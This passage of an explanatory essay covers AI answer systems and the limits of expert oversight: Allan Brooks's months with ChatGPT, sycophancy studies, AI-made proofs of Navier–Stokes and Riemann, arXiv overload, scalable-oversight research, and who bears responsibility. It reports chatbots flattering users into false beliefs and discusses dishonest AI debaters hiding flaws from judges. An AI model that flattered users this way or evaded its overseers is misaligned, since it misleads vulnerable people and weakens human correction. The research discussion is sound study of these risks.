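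Brooks sought a second opinion from Google's Gemini, which replied that if the theory were viable, he would be a genius almost without precedent. That reply took the theory's viability as a premise, when viability was what he needed to test. On 24 May he opened a new chat with Gemini and described the matter neutrally, as a hypothetical case. This time it rated the odds of such a discovery as "approaching 0%". He then passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, until he could no longer believe ChatGPT. He was in effect using Goldman's first kind of evidence, and it worked because he could see which chatbot had run out of answers, even though he could not follow the mathematics.

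By then the conversation had lasted 300 hours and exceeded a million words, according to Fortune China (2025). Brooks had no history of mental illness. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards. Another man, James, was still convinced that he had to rescue his own chatbot when he read about Brooks in the New York Times. Within a few paragraphs, he recognised that the same thing had happened to him.

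So many people came to believe in discoveries like this that in September 2025 a researcher posted a warning on the forum LessWrong. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) lists typical signs: the conversation is long or the chatbot's memory is on, the user has never published in the field, and words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent" keep appearing. Sometimes the chatbot treats the user's doubts as further proof that the idea is sound.

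According to the post, many more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs, but it gives no count. It also predates the mathematical results of 2026. A claimed proof from a leading model now deserves more trust than it did then, especially if the problem was on a public list and the user contributed no theory of their own. Neither was true in Brooks's case.

### How easily models agree

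Sycophancy is a model's excessive tendency to go along with its user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured it in four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, then added a sentence in which the user or another source favoured a different answer. The suggestion was wrong in half of the cases and corrected the model's mistake in the other half.

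Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Opus 5 looks much safer, but when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, it accepted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions designed to reduce sycophancy similarly made models less likely to accept both good and bad corrections.

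Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models give too much weight to any claim in the prompt and are not mainly trying to please anyone. If so, leaving one's own opinion out of the question may help more than asking a chatbot to be brutally honest.

Asking the model to think again is not a reliable check either. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models. A model that changes its answers this easily will abandon correct ones as well as wrong ones. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they had shown they could answer, and found that repeating a wrong opinion over several rounds changed more answers than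 stating it once.

The best models have become much less likely to claim they have proved a false statement. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to prove mathematical claims that recent papers have refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so no expert needs to read it. On the August 2026 set, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model they tested, sometimes did.

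This is good news for anyone who brings a precise mathematical question to a leading model. It is weaker evidence about a case like Brooks's, because the test uses single, well-stated problems, whereas he spent weeks defending a theory that was too vague to refute in that way.

### Conversations that feed on themselves

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. One of them had long discussions about supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The study included only logs that contained delusions and had no comparison group, so it does not show how often such conversations go wrong or whether sycophancy caused the harm.

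*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The user is trying to find out whether a claim is true. The claim is true, and each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of supporting it and a 40% chance of counting against it. In each round, the user says which way they lean, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one.

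An impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random, so 40% of its reports count against the claim. Now suppose the chatbot reports evidence accurately but picks whichever piece fits what the user has just said. If the user expresses doubt, it will report evidence against the claim unless both pieces support it, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The doubting user therefore hears evidence against a true claim in 64% of rounds. Each report changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so someone who starts undecided will be more than 99% sure that the true claim is false after hearing 12 more reports against it than for it.

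Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The simulated users almost never became certain of the falsehood when the chatbot was impartial, but about half did when it always said whatever best confirmed their view, true or not. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made false certainty rarer but did not prevent it. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic did not prevent it either.

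A chatbot that cites only real papers can still mislead a careful reader by its choice of papers. The simulated users are worse off than real people in one way, because they have no other source of information. Brooks's brother, for example, could see that something was wrong without knowing any mathematics, and told him to snap out of it.

### A thousand claims

Claimed discoveries raise the same problem as the drug compounds, since even a good check passes mostly wrong answers if few of the claims are true. Suppose, for illustration, that non-experts bring 1,000 claimed discoveries to a check and that 20 of them are true. If the check passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones, it will pass 19 true claims and 98 false ones, so only about 16% of the claims that pass are true. A person who hears that their theory has passed this check would probably be far more than 16% confident in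 it.

The result depends heavily on where the claims come from. If 500 of the 1,000 were true, the same check would pass 475 true claims and 50 false ones, so about 90% of the passing claims would be true. Private theories developed in long, flattering conversations probably resemble the first group, while proofs that a leading model produces for well-known open problems may be closer to the second.

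A second check can help a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table shows how many of the 20 true claims in 1,000 would survive.

| Second check | True claims left | False claims left | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Passes everything the first check passed | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Always passes half of the false claims the first missed, and 10% of the rest | 18 | 54 | 25% |
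| Independent, with the same error rates as the first | 18 | 10 | 65% |

Goldman proves the general rule. Suppose one source has already accepted a claim. A second source's agreement adds support only if

P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) > P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false)

A second source adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. Goldman's blind followers agree in both cases, so their opinion adds nothing. A critic who reads the first expert's reasons and tries hard to refute them meets the condition, so the second source need not ignore the first.

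For answer systems, a second check is not independent just because it uses another company's model. When Brooks first consulted Gemini, his question already conveyed what he hoped to hear. Pasting one chatbot's verdict into another can also bias the answer, since the models tested by Shapira and colleagues became more likely to adopt a claim when a credible source seemed to support it. A second check is more independent if the checker is given the claim without the first verdict, and more independent still if it relies on something other than a language model, such as a measurement or a formal proof.

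### Relying on what one does not understand

Even a correct answer can leave people with a false idea of how much they know. In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in Nature that AI could give scientists "illusions of understanding". Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon better than they do because a model predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also assume a model is objective, though it reflects the data and choices of the people who built it. Messeri and Crockett warn that if whole fields adopt the same tools, scientists could produce more research but understand less of what they study.

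Their article is an argument about risks and does not measure how common these illusions are. In the biology study, novices who were completely confident were wrong more often than not, with or without AI, so AI did not create their overconfidence.

One objection is that a user's lack of understanding can't be enough to make a technology unsafe, because people safely rely on things they don't understand all the time. Few passengers could explain how an aircraft's control system works, and most patients know little about how their medicines act.

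Passengers and patients have other protection. Engineers test a new aircraft and regulators examine it before it may carry passengers, and new medicines have to go through clinical trials. Thousands of people then use the same product, so failures show up and specialists investigate them. This builds a track record that a novice can appreciate. Goldman points out that rocket scientists had to choose one series of steps out of countless possible ones to reach the moon, and people watching the landing could see, without understanding the calculations, that luck was an unlikely explanation.

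An answer system can earn trust as aircraft do, through a record of use, for tasks that many people give it and whose results somebody checks. A new theory from a private chat has no such record. The comparison with aircraft also assumes that some people understand the machine, and Messeri and Crockett worry about those people. If specialists also begin to mistake a good prediction for an explanation, non-experts lose the protection that made their own ignorance harmless.

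### What a non-expert can do

The first step is to state the claim precisely enough that it could be proved false. "Numbers evolve over time" is too vague to test, but a non-expert can test the claim "This program can read messages protected by standard encryption". A friend encrypts a short message with ordinary software and keeps the original and the key private. If the program can't recover the text, the claim is false as stated. Neither person needs to understand cryptography, and the friend can check the output against the original instead of relying on a chatbot's assurance that the decryption worked. One cryptography expert who answered Brooks set a similar test by sending him puzzles to crack with the theory.

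For claims that are harder to test, eggsyntax recommends giving a written summary to a leading model that has never seen the project, with memory switched off. The prompt should not reveal whose work it is, and should ask for errors as well as strengths. The user should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, because it is tempting to dismiss a critical reply afterwards. Users may also be tempted to show the criticism to the original chatbot, which may well produce arguments against it. This first check takes little effort, and the table shows why passing it should not convince anyone that a claim is right. The next check should not depend on a chatbot.

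It also helps to write down what result would refute the claim before looking. The post suggests registering a prediction publicly and then running an experiment that would fail if the idea were wrong. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner objects that good science does not always work this way, since some researchers build instruments or find a simpler explanation for known facts. He suggests asking whether the person knows the current state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists.

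Most non-experts cannot meet that standard alone and will eventually need a specialist. Specialists receive many such claims and are more likely to read a one-page summary of exactly what is new, the tests that could have refuted the claim, and their results.

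## The limits of expert oversight

Expert oversight is review by trained people who can stop, correct or approve a result before anyone uses it. It works only if the non-expert shows the result to a specialist who has time to read it, can follow it and has better judgement than the machine that produced it. Each of these conditions needs a different remedy when it isn't met. Hiring more reviewers, for example, clears a backlog of papers but doesn't help with a proof that no reviewer can understand.

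### Too many results for too few readers

Researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before a journal reviews them. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the archive's own figures for three Septembers. The 2025 figure comes from Data & Society, and the October figure comes from *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

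| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions doubled over eight years, then doubled again in the next two years. Spending ten minutes on each paper submitted in October would take about 7,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for 44 people.

A reader can spot nonsense in ten minutes, but checking a proof takes longer. If a specialist needed 20 hours for each of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October, reading them all would take 14,440 hours, or more than seven working years. The profession can't simply share out this work, because many of the papers cover subjects that only a few people know well enough.

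Moderators, like novices, can no longer treat good writing as a sign of good work. Data & Society reports that polished, well-referenced but meaningless papers are often impossible to spot without careful reading. A study cited by The Next Web found at least one invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and in one of every 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The rate is still below half a percent, but anyone can look up a reference, so if a paper contains an invented one, probably neither its authors nor anyone else checked it.

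ArXiv has tightened its rules in response. In autumn 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review (The Decoder). In May 2026 it announced a "one-strike" rule. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unmistakable traces of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. A section chair must confirm the penalty, and authors can appeal. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reports doubts that staff can apply the rule to so many papers. The rule also catches only careless authors, since anyone who deletes the instruction and corrects the references will pass.

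Since 1 October, each person may submit only two papers a month across all subjects, including rejected ones. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, points out that papers submitted by a co-author don't count toward a person's limit. Five collaborators could therefore post ten joint papers a month.

Submissions still reached a new record that month. The policy's effect depends on who is behind the surge. Boboris describes a sharp rise in papers per author, which a cap would restrain. Data & Society attributed the 2025 surge mainly to people who had never submitted before, and a limit of two hardly affects someone with one paper. October's figure fits the Data & Society explanation better, though one month is too short to judge the policy.

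Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, objects that "human bandwidth" now determines how much science enters the record. AI tools can take a researcher from one question to the next in days, and Avasthi considers the result human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the answers. Avasthi is right that the cap, which Boboris calls a stopgap, ties the record to human bandwidth. But human bandwidth limited science before the cap too, because a paper that nobody has time to read adds little to what anyone knows. The more serious weakness is that the cap ignores quality, so someone with three important proofs has to wait while someone with two worthless ones doesn't.

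Better checking would not remove the shortage either. *No. 028* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) summarises a warning that the next mathematical paper mills, businesses that produce papers in bulk, will turn out correct proofs instead of fraudulent ones. The proof checker Lean would accept all of them, but someone would still have to work out which few of ten thousand true theorems are worth knowing, which no proof checker can do.

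### Proofs that experts cannot follow

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that a smooth fluid flow can break down under an external force, but nobody can retrace how the system found the proof. According to Awan, nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which ignore a fluid's internal friction. Their result looked promising, so OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful findings between the groups. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, which would take a person 22 working years to read at one minute each.

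The finished paper has only 166 pages, but mathematicians struggled with it too. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complains that the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or show how the ideas connect. Few mathematicians think the proof is wrong, largely because OpenAI also published a Lean version.

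Some of the critics had other reasons to be unhappy with OpenAI. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who called the paper "terribly written", was working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic when OpenAI overtook them. Maynard had signed a statement by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticising AI companies. But Gómez-Serrano uses AI in his own research and expects the proof to be useful after "some serious re-writing". The poor writing is probably due in part to haste, since Buckmaster says his own results, also produced with a lot of help from AI, were rushed out and aren't well written either.

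The Riemann proof was a more extreme case. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from a well-understood family of exceptions, every zero has real part ½. The zeros matter for prime numbers because the sum that defines the function can also be written as a product with one factor for each prime, and the zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from a smooth estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the estimate is off by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that size must be below about 1.1 million, and as the limit *x* increases, the error grows at most slightly faster than the square root of *x*.

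On 20 November, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean without a paper in ordinary language. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than humans have ever written. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that this figure was a joke, that the real one was about 60,000 pages, and that most of the material was probably unnecessary.

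When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, they left the explanation of its ideas to later work. Rubinstein (2026) made an early attempt to explain them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. With help from Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, he had a 164-page guide by 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two supporting estimates. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements, which it does not prove outright. A number theorist can see how the argument fits together but still has to rely on Lean for those thirteen steps.

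On 25 November, lsernau posted a much shorter formal proof online in *grh-lean*. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. At one minute per line, the original would take about 140 working years to read and the shorter version less than eight months. Within five days, reading the whole proof had gone from impossible to possible, though still unpleasant, but reading every line is not the same as understanding the argument.

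#### Knowing that and understanding why

Philosophers have debated computer-assisted proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check more cases than anyone could work through by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is convincing, can be formalized, and is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it works. The four-colour proof was not surveyable, and Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly by experiment, because they relied on the result of running a computer program.

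Tymoczko also imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, whose proofs are so good that colleagues start accepting "Simon says" as a proof in itself. Someone who believes a theorem because a chatbot announced it is in the same position as those colleagues. Using a proof checker also means relying on a machine, but its rules are public and others can reproduce its result.

Paul Humphreys describes what is missing more precisely in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they don't know every element of it that matters for justifying the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements. The Riemann proof was certainly opaque to everyone on 20 November, but the guide and the shorter version are reasons to doubt that it is essentially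 opaque.

A theorem can be certain even if no expert understands its proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, consider this a loss. They argue that proofs have a special place in mathematics because they give readers reasons that each reader can, in principle, check step by step without relying on anyone's word. They want proofs to be intelligible and shareable as well as correct.

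Non-experts already had to take ordinary proofs on an expert's word. A formal proof of a statement that experts have vetted may even give them more reason to believe the theorem is true. But they lose someone who can explain what the result means and where else it leads. Outside mathematics, they also lose someone who knows where a result stops applying. For example, a doctor who understands how a drug leaves the body can foresee that it will build up in a patient with failing kidneys, even if no trial included such patients.

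A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 035* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

Experts have also followed an important AI proof quickly. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros stay a fixed distance from where they would make the estimate least accurate. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported less than two weeks later that specialists had unpacked the argument. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he had helped develop. The proof introduced no new concepts,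 and its fame gave people a reason to study it. A minor theorem by the same model may go unread even if its proof is just as easy to follow.

### When the expert is the weaker judge

In the two cases above, a proof checker could determine whether the result was true. No such checker exists for laboratory advice, so an expert has to judge it, and there is evidence that on some questions the expert's judgement is worse than the machine's.

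The best-known comparison of experts and AI models is the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, April 2025). Specialists wrote its 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories to be hard to answer with a web search. Experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions selected to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

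Strict marking partly explains the low scores, and the answer key came from virologists. The result therefore shows that o3 was more reliable than a single virologist working for a limited time on a colleague's problem, but not that it exceeded the profession's collective knowledge.

Novices using AI later beat the experts on this test too in a study by Zhang and colleagues, who write that even human experts can "no longer reliably evaluate" how well the models perform. But the Active Site trial and later benchmarks give reason to doubt that good written answers lead to good laboratory work. An experienced biologist may be better than the models at judging an actual plate in the lab, even if worse at judging a written troubleshooting question.

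To calculate the value of a weaker judge's approval, suppose a system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. An expert answers the same questions independently and gets 70% right, both among those the system got right and among those it got wrong. The expert approves the system's answer when it matches their own.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert approves | 63 | 3 |
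| Expert objects | 27 | 7 |

The expert approves 66 answers, of which 63 (95%) are right, so approval raises confidence in an answer from 90% to 95%. But when the expert objects, the system is still right in 27 of 34 cases. A user who always followed the expert would end up with 70 correct answers instead of 90.

The expert is much more useful if an objection leads to a test instead of a veto. If an experiment can settle each of the 34 disputed answers out of 100, only the three mistakes that the expert approved will remain. An expert who is right 70% of the time will then have raised the system's accuracy from 90% to 97%.

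Expert oversight works only if the expert forms an opinion independently. A tired reviewer who reads the system's fluent explanation first may approve nearly everything, and the approval is then almost no evidence that a result is correct. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself make a result safer.

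### Results that no expert sees

People with a result usually had to go through experts to get what they needed to use it. Researchers who wanted readers submitted to a journal, whose editor sent the paper to referees. Scientists who wanted to study patients needed a hospital or university, which required approval from an ethics board. Patients needed a doctor's prescription for many medicines, and engineers and chemists usually had a supervisor who reviewed their work before the company used it.

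Each of these arrangements controls a particular action, not what a person may find out, so whether users of an answer system meet an expert depends on what they do after getting an answer.

| Checkpoint | What brings a person to it | Does a private user meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Journal referees | Wanting to publish in a journal | Not if they post the result online or keep it |
| Ethics board | Needing an institution, or funding that requires review | Usually not if they work alone |
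| Prescription | Wanting a restricted medicine | Yes for that medicine, but not for a supplement or for stopping treatment |
| Employer | Doing the work as part of a job | No |

Paul Conyngham faced an ethics review only when he needed a university to make and administer his dog's vaccine. Someone who works in a garage, as Douglas Yao says he did, has no university or employer to require one. A patient who stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice doesn't need anyone's cooperation, so no one reviews the decision, although it may be more dangerous than many that require approval.

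Outsiders may also overestimate how thoroughly research is vetted at some checkpoints. Inside Higher Ed notes that arXiv's stated mission is to share papers quickly and freely, not to check their quality. When a non-expert's paper appears there, a moderator has screened it, but nobody has verified the result.

People who do look for an expert may not find one. Allan Brooks wrote to specialists and government agencies, but another chatbot changed his mind. To a specialist with an overfull inbox, his message would have looked much like the others. The shortage of experts therefore adds to the number of results that no expert sees.

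### Helping a weaker judge

Researchers in AI safety have long expected AI systems to surpass the people who check them, and have looked for ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger system. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The judge only needs to be able to tell which system wins the argument, not to find the answer.

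Debate can help because the two sides narrow down what they disagree about. Suppose one system presents an argument with 17 million steps, which would take the judge more than a lifetime to check, and the other says it contains a mistake. The critic says which half the mistake is in, then which half of that half, and so on. After 25 rounds a single step is left, and the judge only has to decide whether that step is valid.

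The method assumes that the critic can find the mistake. A dishonest system might build an argument so tangled that nobody can locate the flaw, even if everyone suspects there is one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) propose a form of debate to address this problem. They prove that an honest system can win without much more computation than its opponent, provided the argument is not too sensitive to small changes in the estimated probabilities of its parts.

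Experiments with debate give mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two models argued for different answers and could quote passages, which a program checked against the text. The judges got 88% right, compared with 60% for people without this help. But these judges lacked information, while a non-expert may have the full text of a difficult proof and lack the skill to judge it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge strong ones. Debate clearly helped judges who couldn't see the source text, but the gain over judging alone was much less consistent on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where judges lacked ability rather than information.

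Oversight also becomes less likely to succeed as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system widens. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured this gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. For a gap of that size, the paper estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game and 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code. These figures come from games between AI models, so they are a poor guide to how often a particular doctor or mathematician would succeed.

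Another way to test oversight is to give non-experts an AI model and have experts judge the results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than the model alone or people without it. In Zhang and colleagues' biology study, which used 2025 models, novices using a model often did worse than the model alone. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the pooled experiments, in which people added less when the AI was better than they were.

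This kind of test also depends on experts who can recognise the right answer. If individual virologists score 22%, one virologist can't grade the answers alone. Researchers then need several specialists to agree on an answer key, or a laboratory experiment to provide one, and both are slower and more expensive than asking a single expert.

### From checking answers to choosing questions

Some people think experts should spend less time checking answers and more time deciding which questions are worth asking. In *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) calls for a new way of assessing which questions and answers matter, with people at the centre. This division of labour would be sensible for now, because Lean can check proofs far faster than people can, while choosing and ranking were among the tasks models did worst in the LabBench tests.

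Models may also improve at choosing problems, and experts may get worse at it. Mathematicians learn which problems are promising partly by working through proofs and finding out why attempts fail. If students stop doing that because a machine is faster, the next generation may have less judgement to contribute. Nobody has had time to measure whether this is happening.

Experts also have little say over which questions the most powerful systems work on. OpenAI set its agents to work on the Millennium problems in September after hearing rumours that others had solved two of them. NPR estimates that the Navier–Stokes run would have cost $6 million to $10 million at the company's public prices. After the protests, OpenAI set up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and share new results, but said the group would not advise on the pace of its internal work.

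Private users choose their own questions, though experts can influence the choice indirectly. Liam Price found his problem on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems, which also records previous attempts. Maintaining such a list takes much less work than reading thousands of manuscripts, and it directs amateurs towards questions whose answers specialists will want to read. It doesn't influence people like Conyngham, whose question arose from a dog's illness.

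## Who is accountable for the result

Suppose Mara, who has a rare illness that keeps getting worse, asks an answer system for a treatment, and it proposes a compound nobody has ever made. A contract laboratory, a company that makes substances to order, produces the compound and labels it "for research use only", although Mara had mentioned in an email that she meant to take it. Her doctor declines to supervise. She injects the compound at home with the help of her brother Tom, and it badly damages her liver. In another version, Mara is fine, but Tom pricks himself on a used needle and has a severe reaction.

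"Who is accountable for this?" could mean who has to explain what happened, who gets the credit for the compound, who is to blame for the injury, or who pays for it. With a human expert, one person is often the answer to all four. A surgeon who devises a new operation can explain it, gets the credit if it works, takes the blame if carelessness causes harm, and carries the insurance that pays the patient.

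In Mara's case, explanation, credit, blame and liability don't all fall to the same party. The developer can produce the conversation but probably can't explain why the model chose this compound, and the laboratory can explain only how it made the compound. If the compound had worked, the newspapers would have written about Mara. Several people could share the blame, and a court might order a company to pay even if nobody there did anything wrong.

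An outsider may also be the one to explain a failure, as when a microbiologist who had no part in the AI study of enzymes worked out what was wrong with it. An interviewer asked Thomas whether the builder of such a model, its user or a government agency was responsible for its failures. Thomas replied that the problem occurs at many levels, and that science offers no funding or recognition for finding the errors.

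### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody is to blame for what some machines do. In his view, people are responsible for their actions only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. This is enough to settle who is responsible for an ordinary machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and whoever operates it as specified takes over control. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

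A machine that learns doesn't fit this arrangement, because nobody can specify its behaviour in advance. Programmers train a neural network on examples and can find out what it has learned only by testing it. Applied to Mara, the argument goes like this:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they could control and foresee it.
2. Mara could not, because she had no way to tell why the system proposed this compound or what it would do to her.
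3. The developer could not either, because its engineers didn't write this answer and couldn't have predicted it.
4. Nobody else controlled the answer.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for the result.

Matthias thinks society must either give up machines that learn, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close. He was thinking especially of machines that keep learning while people use them, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office building. A chatbot's underlying model usually stays the same between updates, so its developer can test it more thoroughly than Matthias assumed, but cannot test it on every question users might ask.

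The weakest step is the claim about the user. Mara couldn't foresee damage to her liver in particular, but she could foresee that an untested compound might hurt her, and she chose to inject it. Drivers who wear a blindfold can't foresee whom they will hit, but that doesn't excuse them. Acting on an unverified answer can be blameworthy even if the user had no influence on the answer.

How much blame Mara deserves depends on what else she could have done. If every approved treatment had failed, as Sid Sijbrandij's had, gambling with her own body might be reasonable. It would be much harder to defend letting Tom handle the needle without telling him that nobody had tested the compound. She would also deserve less blame if a chatbot had spent weeks reassuring her, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks, because that would have damaged the judgement she needed to doubt it.

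The claim about the developer rests on a confusion between foreseeing a particular error and foreseeing that errors will happen. Suppose people ask a system 20 million health questions a day and one answer in 100,000 is dangerous. The developer can't know which answers those will be, but it can know that there will be about 200 a day, and it can decide whether to add safeguards or stop answering such questions. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't rule out an error in a given case. That is true, but people routinely blame a company that sold a product knowing it would injure a certain number of customers. Matthias himself allows in a footnote that the maker of a lift might be responsible for selling it without disclosing its dangers.

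He also considers having a human expert verify every answer and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because his example is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, where there is no expert to ask. Mara had a doctor, who said no, and the laboratory's chemists knew what she planned to do, so in her case there were people who could have taken responsibility.

In some cases, someone would still get hurt even though everyone took reasonable care. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. His argument is therefore mainly about blame, because a legislature can make someone pay without finding anyone at fault, though it can't create an explanation in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*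 notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that it gets harder to say who was responsible as systems become more complex.

### Can someone who typed the question take the credit?

Scientific journals tie credit to accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, expects authors to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. An AI system can't be an author under these rules because it can't take responsibility for the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in all fields, takes the same position, and both expect authors to disclose how they used AI.

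Mara might meet most of these conditions by choosing the question and writing the paper, but she would have difficulty with accountability. The medical editors require authors to make sure that someone investigates any doubts about a paper's accuracy, though not every author has to understand every part of it. Liam Price could promise an investigation because some of his seven co-authors were specialists. If Mara worked alone, she could only take a reader's objection to the chatbot.

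Patent law has a stricter test. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for US patents that named his AI system as the sole inventor, and in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in Thaler v. Vidal that only a human being can be an inventor. The US patent office's instructions to its examiners, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), treat AI systems as tools comparable to laboratory equipment. Examiners apply the same test whether or not the inventor used AI. The inventor must have formed in their own mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that a person with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research, so a general goal or research plan is not enough.

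When Mara typed her question, she had only a goal, so she had not yet invented anything. It is less clear whether reading the answer made her an inventor. In her favour, the guidance lets inventors use ideas from other sources, including AI, and if the system is only a tool, she could not have taken the idea from another inventor. But she received the idea from the system, and the test requires an inventor to form it.

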